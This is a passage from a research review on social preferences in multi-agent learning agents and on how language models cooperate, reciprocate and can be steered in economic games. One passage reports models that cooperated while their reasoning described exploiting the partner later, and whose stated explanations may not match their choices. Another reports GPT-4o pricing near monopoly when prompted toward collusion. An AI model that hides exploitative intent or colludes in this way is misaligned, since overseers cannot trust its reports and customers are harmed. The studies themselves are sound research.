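Concern for the total can leave some agents with nothing, as the altruistic populations show, and agents that want only equality can be satisfied when everyone is equally poor. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) combines the two concerns in one formula. The paper appeared online in July 2026 but carries the notice of a 2022 conference, so the experiments are probably several years old.

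If x is the total reward an agent will get from now on and y is the total its partner will get, with later rewards counting for less, the agent maximises

[s × x^ρ + (1 − s) × y^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here s is the weight on the agent's own reward. When ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average, and lower values of ρ penalise inequality more. In Clean Up, the researchers used s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With these settings, if both agents get five apples, the outcome is worth 5 to the agent. Ten apples for its partner and none for itself are worth 1.7, and ten for itself and none for its partner are worth 0.02. The formula uses future rewards, so an agent cleaning the river now does not count as badly off if it will soon pick apples.

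The main experiments had two agents. In Clean Up, the researchers made half of all cleaning attempts fail. They compared agents using the new formula with selfish agents, inequity-averse agents, and agents that each received the group's average reward, with ten training runs for each type. Both agents learned to clean regularly in nine of the ten runs with the new formula, two of the runs with inequity aversion, and none of the others. Agents that received the group's average reward did almost as much cleaning in total as those using the new formula, but one of the pair did all of it, and they collected 42% less.

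In Harvest, the pair using the new formula, with ρ raised to 0.6, collected 0.72 apples per step. The average-reward pair collected 0.58, the selfish pair 0.49 and the inequity-averse pair 0.43. By the end of an episode, the other three pairs had picked almost all the apples, while the pair using the new formula was still collecting them at a steady rate. This comparison apparently uses only one training run per method.

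Changing one number at a time separated the effects of altruism and dislike of inequality. In Clean Up, agents cleaned more as the weight on their partner rose, but when they gave almost no weight to themselves, both the work and the rewards became very unequal. A stronger dislike of inequality spread the work and the rewards more evenly without increasing total cleaning. In Harvest, altruism stopped agents from using up the apples. Dislike of inequality alone did little, because selfish agents already earned nearly equal amounts while using up the apples.

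It is harder to tell why the new agents beat the inequity-averse ones, because they differed in two ways. The new agents cared about the partner's reward as well as equality, and they looked at future rewards instead of past ones. A weight of 0.3 on oneself means caring more than twice as much about the partner as about oneself, far more than the average person does in Nunnari and Pozzi's estimates. The researchers did not test the agents with selfish partners, who might exploit them, but they did notice that the agents rarely punished free riders.

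### Agents that cannot see each other's rewards

All of these methods require each agent to know the others' rewards. A simulation can supply that information, but two self-driving cars from different manufacturers would have no reason to share their objectives. Mohamed and colleagues therefore trained agents that use their own experience to estimate others' rewards. During training, each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. It also receives the other agents' observations and actions, and uses what it has learned to estimate their rewards. For example, an agent that has picked apples can recognise when another agent has earned a reward for picking them.

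The researchers used these estimates in two ways. Some agents added a social term to their reward, as Hughes and colleagues' agents did. Others kept their reward unchanged but learned from it differently, becoming more likely to repeat an action if others' prospects also improved after it. When such an agent stripped a patch in Harvest, the others' prospects fell, and the agent became less likely to do so again.

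The table compares these agents with selfish ones and with agents that were told the true rewards. "Benevolent" agents value the others' average reward. Among the agents with estimates, the benevolent ones used the second method and the inequity-averse ones used the first. Each figure is an average of eight training runs.

| Agents | Clean Up, five agents: total | Clean Up: poorest agent | Harvest, seven agents: total | Harvest: poorest agent |
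|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Benevolent, estimates | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

In Clean Up, estimates worked about as well as true rewards, and the inequity-averse agents did better with them. Every agent in those groups took about a fifth of the apples, and they shared the cleaning much more evenly than the other groups. The improvement probably came not from the estimates themselves but from counting what another agent was likely to earn in future, since the agents with true rewards counted only past earnings. An agent that looks only at past earnings sees a cleaner as poor, so it stops eating if it strongly dislikes being ahead. Adding expected future earnings roughly doubled the harvest of the inequity-averse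 agents with estimates. Wei and colleagues addressed the same problem by using future rewards.

In Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards produced more, but one agent took almost everything. In a control, agents ignored each other and only the scale of their own reward changed. These agents earned 302 in total, and the poorest earned 31, more than the poorest agent earned under any of the social preferences. A fairer result in this game therefore does not prove that the agents' concern for each other produced it.

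Mohamed and colleagues used a third game, Escape Room, in which some agents must take a loss so that others can gain. With five agents, a door opens only if at least three pull a lever at the same time, and each of them loses 1 by doing so. Any agent at the door then earns 10. The best possible total is 17, and selfish agents earn about nothing. The inequity-averse agents with estimates reached 17 in every run, but the same three agents pulled the lever each time while the other two left. The researchers then had each agent track everyone's past earnings and discount its own gains when it had been ahead. The group's total fell to about 13, but even the poorest agent had positive earnings. The total fell because the agents had no signal showing whose turn it was. Exactly three pulled the lever at the first step 18% of the time, as expected if each decided independently. As in the meeting game,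 concern for others gave the agents a reason to share but did not coordinate them.

The researchers also weakened some of the method's assumptions. When agents could see only the area around them, the benevolent ones still cooperated, but cooperation among the inequity-averse ones collapsed because they predicted the future from a narrow view and reacted to inequalities that did not exist. When two of the five agents in Clean Up valued an apple at 2 instead of 1, the group still cooperated. No group gave either kind of agent more apples, so those two ended up with about twice the reward of the others. The study did not cover agents whose rewards come from different kinds of events, for whom a model of their own reward would be little use. During training, the agents also still needed to know what the others observed and did, which competing companies might be just as unwilling to share.

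Someone also has to choose how much the agents care about each other. In these studies, the researchers tried many settings and kept those that scored best, so the result depends on which score they used. Mohamed and colleagues chose once by total reward and once by Nash welfare, which is based on the product of the agents' rewards, so it falls sharply when any agent gets little. In Clean Up with five agents, the agents chosen by total reward earned 1,405 in total and left the poorest with 5. When the researchers chose by Nash welfare, they picked the inequity-averse agents with estimates, which earned 4% less in total (1,353) but left the poorest with 252. A company that trained only one of the agents might prefer to choose by that agent's reward.

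Good settings may not carry over to even slightly larger groups, either. When Mohamed and colleagues trained nine agents in Harvest instead of seven, with new settings chosen for that size, five of the six social learners they compared had large negative totals. In groups of seven, the sixth had done no better than selfish agents.

### Caring about some agents and not others

People usually care more about some people than others. Gao and Ventresca placed agents in a network and let each one add the full rewards of certain neighbours to its own. In one version, an agent valued all its neighbours. In another, it valued only those with which it formed a triangle of three mutually linked agents. In a third, it valued neighbours on its shortest path to the agent that most often lies on the shortest paths between other agents. They trained groups of 5 to 20 agents in Harvest and Clean Up and compared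 them with five selfish agents without a network. They wanted to see how position in the network affects behaviour, and did not test whether these preferences solve the dilemmas better than other methods.

When agents valued all their neighbours in Clean Up, a best-connected agent did most of the cleaning and earned the least. The clearest case is a star, in which a central agent is linked to four others that have no links to each other. The central agent did nothing but clean in all five training runs. It valued four other agents as much as itself, while each of them valued only the central agent, which picked no apples.

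Selfish agents can exploit agents that care about others. In one network of five agents, three formed a triangle and valued each other, while the other two valued only themselves. In Clean Up, the three divided the work, with some only cleaning and some only picking apples for the group. The two outsiders never cleaned but benefited from the others' work. They also collected more than the triangle's members in Harvest.

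When agents valued the main connector, the benefits of position reversed. The connector hardly cleaned, and the others did the work so that it could pick apples. Agents in the same place in a network can therefore be the richest or the poorest, depending on which links the group values.

In Harvest, some agents that cared about others fired their beam more than the rest. In the triangles, one member typically fired about three times as often as the other two. Gao and Ventresca interpret this as altruistic punishment, in which an agent gives up some reward to protect apples for the agents it values. The agents' low earnings fit that explanation, but the measure counts how often an agent fires, not which agents it hits. In the star, the central agent failed to learn this behaviour in three of five runs. The outer agents then fired at each other to compete for apples, and the group earned less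 than in any other network.

The study tested each kind of concern separately and at full strength. It does not show what would happen if agents cared less about their neighbours or could choose their own links. Wang and Wu's model suggests that choosing partners would matter, since agents that value each other could stop partnering with free riders.

### Working out how altruistic an agent is

An agent that deals with strangers would do better if it could tell how much they care about others. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to infer this from behaviour. They assumed that each agent maximises

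its own reward + λ × the average of the others' own rewards,

where λ is its level of altruism and may be negative. The observer knows neither λ nor what the agents find rewarding.

Kindness is easy to confuse with indifference. Suppose a chef always lets his colleague serve the food. He may be kind to a colleague who enjoys serving, or he may not care about serving. It would help to see him with a second colleague, who likes to cook and has no interest in serving. If he now serves the food and leaves the cooking to her, he was probably being kind.

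Villin and Dimitrakakis proved more generally that an observer can work out every agent's level of altruism exactly, and that agent's own rewards up to a constant that does not affect its choices. This works if the observer sees each agent in two groups, and the agent's partners behave differently enough in the two for its actions to have different effects. When there is one more agent than a group can hold, three groups can be enough. The proof assumes that the observer knows the agents' policies exactly and that the agents are in a kind of equilibrium where each chooses better actions more often, but not always.

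Real observers see only a limited number of actions, so the researchers developed a two-step statistical method. It first estimates which policies could have produced the observed actions, then looks for rewards and levels of altruism under which those policies would be close to the best response to each other. They tested it on randomly generated three-player games and on a simulated kitchen with three chefs, two of whom work at a time. In the first two columns of the table, random guessing would produce an error of 1.

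| Method | Random games: error in altruism | Kitchen: error in altruism | Kitchen: error in the chef's result with an AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, several groups | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| New method, one group | 0.352 | 0.076 | 0.330 |
| Earlier method, one group | 0.855 | 0.080 | 0.450 |

All methods received the same number of observations, so the gain came from seeing agents in different groups. However, another of the researchers' methods had an error of only 0.059 in the random games after seeing just one group. But it assumed that agents make exactly the kind of mistakes built into the simulation, and it did less well in games with four players.

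The last column of the table shows a test of a practical use. The chefs in the simulation were selfish or slightly spiteful. The researchers replaced one of them with an AI partner that used the estimated rewards and any level of altruism they chose, then compared how the remaining chef did with how he would have done with a partner that knew the true rewards. When the estimates came from several groups, making the partner more altruistic helped the chef almost exactly as much as it would have with the true rewards. With the earlier method's estimates, more altruism did not help him and sometimes made him worse off, since a partner that is wrong about what someone wants can do more harm when it tries harder to help.

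The study used only simulated agents, which followed the same model that the researchers then fitted to their behaviour. The largest environment, the kitchen, had 3,420 possible states. The model also assumes that agents know each other's rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher's responders do not fit it, because they treated the same offer differently depending on what else the proposer could have done. A single level of altruism also could not describe a chef who blocks only the colleagues who have blocked him.

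## Do language models act as if they cared about others' outcomes?

The agents in the apple-picking games acted as if they cared about each other because researchers had written that concern into the formula for their rewards. Language models have no such formula. Their developers train them to predict text and then to give answers that people approve of, and their behaviour in games comes from that training.

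Researchers can ask three separate questions about a language model: how it plays, whether a stable utility function (such as a fixed weight on the other player's payoff) describes its play, and whether they can change that function. For example, a model that cooperates in every dilemma may do so only because it tends to pick whichever option comes first.

### How 25 models play

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games. The models ranged from GPT-4o Mini, from 2024, to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026. The developers of those last three have since released newer models.

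Each prompt described the rules, the number of rounds and everything that had happened so far. Neutral letters such as J and F stood for the actions, and both the letters and their order varied at random. Most games lasted ten rounds. In all, the models made about 827,000 decisions.

The language models played similarly in games of coordination and competition. Each coordinated successfully between 62% and 85% of the time, and their play was generally close to the theoretical benchmarks, such as bidding what an item is worth to the bidder in an auction where that is the best strategy.

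Cooperation varied far more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso measured it over ten games: four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma (including the example dilemma and the 4-3-2-0 dilemma), three public-goods games, and one game each about a shared resource, a shared restaurant bill and a crowded bar.

| Developer and average | Models that played fixed strategies and each other | Models that played only fixed strategies |
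|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 60.2% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 39.8% (39.3% in thinking mode) | Sonnet 4.5: 69.0%; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9%; Opus 4.5: 70.4%; Opus 4.6: 71.5% |
| Alibaba, 49.4% | Qwen 3.5 Flash: 49.4% | |
| Mistral, 37.5% | Ministral 14B: 37.5% | |
| Google, 35.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3%; 2.5 Flash: 28.5% (26.5% in thinking mode); 3 Flash: 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2%; 3.1 Pro: 35.7% |
| DeepSeek, 33.8% | V3: 31.0%; R1: 36.6% | |
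| OpenAI, 29.6% | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3%; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5%; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1%; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3%; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% | GPT-4.1: 53.7%; GPT-5.3: 23.0%; GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
| Meta, 19.9% | Llama 3.3 70B: 19.9% | |

The two columns of models are not strictly comparable. To save money, Affonso ran the nine models on the right only against fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat or constant defection, and only once for each game and opponent. The other 16 also played each other and themselves, five times per pairing. The 48-fold figure compares a model on the left with one on the right. The spread is 38-fold within the left column and about threefold within the right.

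A model's opponents affect how often it cooperates, because most models respond to cooperation by cooperating. Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, and Haiku 4.5's only 50%. If Haiku had met opponents as cooperative as Opus's and reacted in its usual way, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round instead of 37%, closing almost half the gap with Opus. This estimate is rough, since some of Opus's opponents cooperated because Opus did.

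Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts cooperation better than its size or generation does. This is clearest for Anthropic, whose four larger models all cooperated more than any other model. Cooperation rates among OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7%, so knowing that OpenAI made a model does little to predict how often it cooperates. Affonso also reports a 33-fold fall in cooperation between OpenAI models, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Cooperation fell eightfold from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, and GPT-5.4 cooperated almost as often as GPT-4o Mini, though against different opponents.

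### Reciprocity and the last round

How a model responds to its opponent is better evidence of its motives than its average rate of cooperation. The table shows how often five models cooperated after the opponent had cooperated, after the opponent had defected, and in the last two rounds.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
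| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The first four reciprocate strongly. A fixed weight on the opponent's payoff would not produce this in a single round of the example dilemma, where a moderate altruist cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators. The models' reciprocity could be intrinsic or instrumental.

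The last round helps tell these apart, because cooperating then cannot bring any later gain. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 almost always defected in it, as players would if they had cooperated only for the sake of later rounds. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not have worked out what the last round implies.

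Unlike the reciprocators, Llama 3.3 cooperated less after cooperation (14% of the time) than after defection (22%), a pattern that Affonso says matches no known strategy. But a moderate altruist with a fixed weight would also cooperate more after defection in three of the four dilemmas. The difference is small and comes from ten games combined, so it is weak evidence that Llama is such an altruist.

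Llama's results also show that a model's behaviour in one kind of game may not carry over to another. Llama scored 0.59 on Affonso's trust index, slightly above the average for Anthropic's models. The index is based on games in which one player sends money that the other may not return. The evidence on bargaining is unclear. Affonso says that cooperative models do not demand less when dividing a sum, but also reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% of it and that OpenAI's newest models demanded more.

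### Do models change over time as people do?

People usually contribute about half their tokens in the first round of a public-goods game and much less by the last. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (August 2026) tested whether groups of language models do the same. The twelve models, mostly released in 2024 and 2025, were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results do not show how the strongest models behave.

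Four copies of a model played ten rounds of a game in which each contributed token returned 0.4 to every member. Pairs of copies also played ten rounds of the example dilemma.

| | Cooperation in the dilemma | Contribution in round 1 | Contribution in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (benchmarks used in the study) | 20–50% | 50% | 15% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95% | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 85% | 50% | 50% |
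| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 57% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 40% | 48% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 7% | 50% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 50% | 99% |
| Phi-3 mini | 83% | 53% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 54% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 55% | 97% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 73% | Too few runs | Too few runs |

Eight of the eleven models with usable results started close to the human level. Only Qwen3 32B reduced its contributions over time, and it started where people usually end. Seven models contributed more by the last round, and three never changed their contributions. In a simple simulation of players who match what others give, contributions fell from 48% to 7%, so the rules of the game allow the decline seen in people.

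The option to punish others also affected some models differently from people. In a well-known human experiment, contributions rose when players could punish others by paying to reduce their earnings. With the same option, final contributions fell significantly in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare. The models that spent most on punishment had the largest falls.

One of these models, Qwen3 4B, is hard to describe with any fixed weight on others' payoffs. It put everything into the common pool but never cooperated in the dilemma. Contributing a token lowers a player's own payoff by 0.6 and raises the others' payoffs by 1.2 in total, so in a single round, contributing makes sense for a player whose weight r on each other player's payoff is at least 1/2. A player with that weight would also cooperate with a defector in the example dilemma, where a weight above 1/4 is enough.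 Qwen3 4B instead defected in every round against a copy of itself that did the same.

### Why cooperation does not reveal altruism

Even a model with stable preferences may not act on them perfectly. Suppose a player in the example dilemma is sure that the other will cooperate, and cooperates 30% of the time. She may be selfish and careless, or she may care about the other player and be more careful. A standard formula for imperfect choice gives the probability of cooperating as

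1 / (1 + e^(−β × d)),

where d is the utility gained by cooperating rather than defecting, and β measures how closely choices follow utility. At β = 0 the player chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always takes the better option. Against a cooperator d is 3r − 2, and against a defector it is 4r − 1.

| Player | Cooperates with a cooperator | Cooperates with a defector |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0, β = 0.42 | 30% | 40% |
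| r = 1/2, β = 1.69 | 30% | 84% |

A researcher can distinguish the two players from the second column but not from the first, so separating preferences from mistakes requires observing choices under different incentives.

Foresight causes a similar problem. Suppose Bob cooperates in the first of two rounds and then copies Ann's previous move. If Ann is selfish and considers only the current round, she defects both times and gets a total of 6. If she is selfish but plans ahead, she cooperates first and then defects for a total of 8, so her cooperation in the first round comes from better planning rather than kindness.

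In October 2026, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, proposed a way to estimate preferences and decision errors together. If x is the model's total earnings, y its partner's and E the effect on the environment, its utility is proportional to

m × [(1 − t)x + t × y] − q × |x − y| + n × E.

The weights m, q and n show how much money, equality and the environment matter, and their absolute values add up to 1. A negative q means a preference for inequality. The altruism parameter t is the partner's share of the concern for money, so t = 1/3 is equivalent to a weight r of 1/2 when the other terms don't matter.

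The rest of the model describes how these preferences become choices. Besides β, it estimates how much the player discounts later results, how often the player looks only one step ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last choice and how often it picks at random. The method searches for combinations of preferences and habits that make the observed choices likely. Several combinations may fit about equally well, and the estimates include this uncertainty.

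The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in a public-goods game, a game about preventing a shared loss and a game about using a shared resource. For each game they created 500 situations that differed in length, starting wealth, returns and environmental stakes, so that selfishness, altruism and a dislike of inequality would often favour different actions. The prompt stated the fixed rule that the partner followed, so the researchers did not have to guess what the model expected its partner to do.

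They also gave the models 15 sets of simple choices, many of them adapted from tests of human preferences, such as choosing between two divisions of money. The preferences estimated from these choices did not consistently predict the models' choices in the games. Estimates from one game did help predict choices in the others. Allowing for mistakes also improved predictions for situations the researchers had held back.

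These results suggest that some of a model's priorities persist from one dilemma to another, and that a questionnaire is a poor way to find them. The formula still cannot represent two motives that matter elsewhere: simple spite, because t cannot be negative, and intrinsic reciprocity, because the weights do not depend on the partner's behaviour. If the models in Affonso's study cooperate in the last round to reward a cooperative partner, a researcher using this method would have to attribute that cooperation to altruism, a dislike of inequality or error.

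### Do the stated reasons help?

Language models can also explain their choices, which offers another kind of evidence about motives. In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) separately scored actions, stated reasoning and messages to other players in 24 mixed-motive games. They tested 50 people and 11 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2.

They found cases in which a model cooperated while its reasoning described an opportunity to exploit the other player later. A measure based only on actions would count this as cooperation. The three scores could also differ widely. In games with hidden information, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, a version built for reasoning, averaged 94 for its reasoning, 78 for its actions and 58 for its messages. The best models got better results than people, but people were more consistent across the three measures.

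Scores on this benchmark reward skilful play as well as cooperation, so a high score does not mean that a model is altruistic. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the reasoning, although it was also one of the models under test. A model's written explanation may not describe how it made its choice.

### Changing a model's generosity from the inside

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the source of a model's choices in its internal activity. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, to divide 100 units of money in a dictator game. When the prompt gave it no role, the model gave away 46.4% on average, well above the human average of 28%. It gave 49.1% when the prompt described it as generous and 22.1% when the prompt described it as selfish.

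The prompts for the two roles differed by one word, so the researchers could compare the activity each produced. This activity consists of long lists of numbers in which many signals overlap. To separate these signals, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into many features, few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea. The researchers picked the 2,048 features (about 0.02% of the total) that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts.

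They then tested whether these features affected the model's choices. While the model was answering the generous prompt, they set some features to their values under the selfish prompt. Changing 328 features that were relatively more active in tasks requiring several steps of reasoning cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the difference in giving between the two prompts. Changing a similar number of features associated with quick judgements cut it by 1.0 point, and changing random features from the rest of the set cut it by 0.6.

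Finally, they combined the differences into a single direction and pushed the model's activity along it, using a prompt that assigned no role. The model's gifts moved towards an equal split or towards nothing, depending on which way they pushed. The same direction worked in games they hadn't used to find it. In the trust game, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money, compared with 43.2% after a push towards generosity and 2.8% after a push towards selfishness. Its contributions to a public good moved the same way.

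As a check, the researchers applied the same pushes while the model worked on three reasoning puzzles that had numerical answers. The answers hardly changed, so the direction does not simply make the model give larger numbers.

This direction may have more to do with equal shares than with altruism. The same push raised the lowest offer that the model would accept in the ultimatum game. A dislike of inequality would give a responder a reason to reject more offers, but altruism would not. Some of the features that the researchers could interpret as strategic promoted words such as "split" and "equal", and others promoted "zero" and "minimal".

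### Training selfish and Kantian models

Researchers can also change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on selected examples. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* reports such an experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Before fine-tuning, the model cooperated a great deal and reacted little when the payoffs changed.

The researchers solved versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trust game and the ultimatum game for a selfish player and for *homo moralis*, who gives some weight to what would happen if the other player acted as she does. They trained one copy of GPT-4o on the selfish solutions and another on the moral ones, together with the reasoning behind each solution. In these games, each copy followed its intended preferences more consistently than the original model did.

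They next had the models set prices repeatedly in a simulated market with two firms. One kind of prompt implicitly encouraged the firms to keep prices high together, and another emphasised competition. The table compares the prices with those in the Nash equilibrium of a single round.

| Model | Prompt that encouraged collusion | Prompt that emphasised competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Near the monopoly price | Slightly above equilibrium |
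| Selfish copy | Moderately above equilibrium | At equilibrium |
| Moral copy | Above equilibrium, but lowest of the three | Well below equilibrium |

The moral copy also reacted least to the change of prompt. Its low prices would benefit customers, but its utility function implies higher prices if only the two firms' profits count. Suppose each firm has no costs and sells 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. Two selfish firms charge 0.67 in equilibrium. Two *homo moralis* firms charge 0.80 with a degree of morality of 1/2, and the monopoly price of 1 with a degree of 1. They charge more because each considers what it would earn if both charged the same price, and raising that shared price increases both firms' profits up to the monopoly price.

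So fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour in a new setting, but the model apparently didn't apply the formula exactly. It may have learned a broader idea of moral conduct that includes customers. This would help buyers here but make the model harder to predict from the utility function used to train it.

The researchers also asked both copies about self-driving cars. Both approved of cars that would save the greatest number of people, but only the selfish copy became less willing to buy one when family members would be at risk. The original GPT-4o consistently favoured other people over itself.

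### Memory, wording, roles and stakes

Descriptions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ultimatum game are common in the text that language models learn from, so a model may be repeating a familiar result instead of responding to the payoffs. Bin Tareaf tested this by changing the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour was no longer advantageous. In one version of the ultimatum game, a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points instead of nothing, so a responder who wants the most points should reject any offer below 40.

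Only R1-Distill, the one model of the twelve trained specifically for reasoning, did this reliably. Two others raised the lowest offer they accepted but not far enough, and two lowered it. Qwen3 32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, a threshold close to people's in the ordinary game. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when refusing would have given it 40. An average rejection rate would hide these differences.

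In another test, Bin Tareaf changed the dilemma so that cooperation was the best action in every round. Qwen3 32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of last rounds. Two other models also defected in the last round, although they too had nothing to gain. These results cast some doubt on whether Gemini 3 Pro defected in round ten out of strategic calculation, because a model could also have learned that players defect at the end. Testing Gemini on the changed dilemma would help decide between these explanations.

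Wording can matter as much as payoffs. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points in Qwen3 14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1. Such large effects were not typical. Presenting the same information differently had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the prompt's content, such as its moral tone or the player's described character, had a significant effect in 56 of 111. Asking Qwen3 8B to reason step by step cut its cooperation by 99 points. Affonso randomized the letters and ordering, which keeps a preference for one position from biasing the averages, but did not test different cover stories at scale.

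Models may also be playing a role. Describing the player as self-interested reduced cooperation from 100% to zero in both Gemma 2 and Qwen3 8B. Abels and colleagues gave their models 24 descriptions of what to value, ranging from pure self-interest to concern for other people, equality or the environment. The estimated weights broadly followed the descriptions but differed between models and games, so a prompt can change a model's priorities without setting them precisely. Zhang and colleagues found their direction by comparing two roles, so it may partly represent playing a generous character, although it also worked when the prompt assigned no role.

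The hardest objection to test is that nothing is at stake for the model. Raising a person's payment gives that person more to gain, while raising the number of points in a prompt changes only the text. Experiments with altered payoffs can show whether a model responds to the numbers, but not whether it would behave the same way when its choices affect someone's money. Affonso regards negotiations with real economic stakes as an important next test, since an agent that buys or bargains for a customer spends that customer's money.
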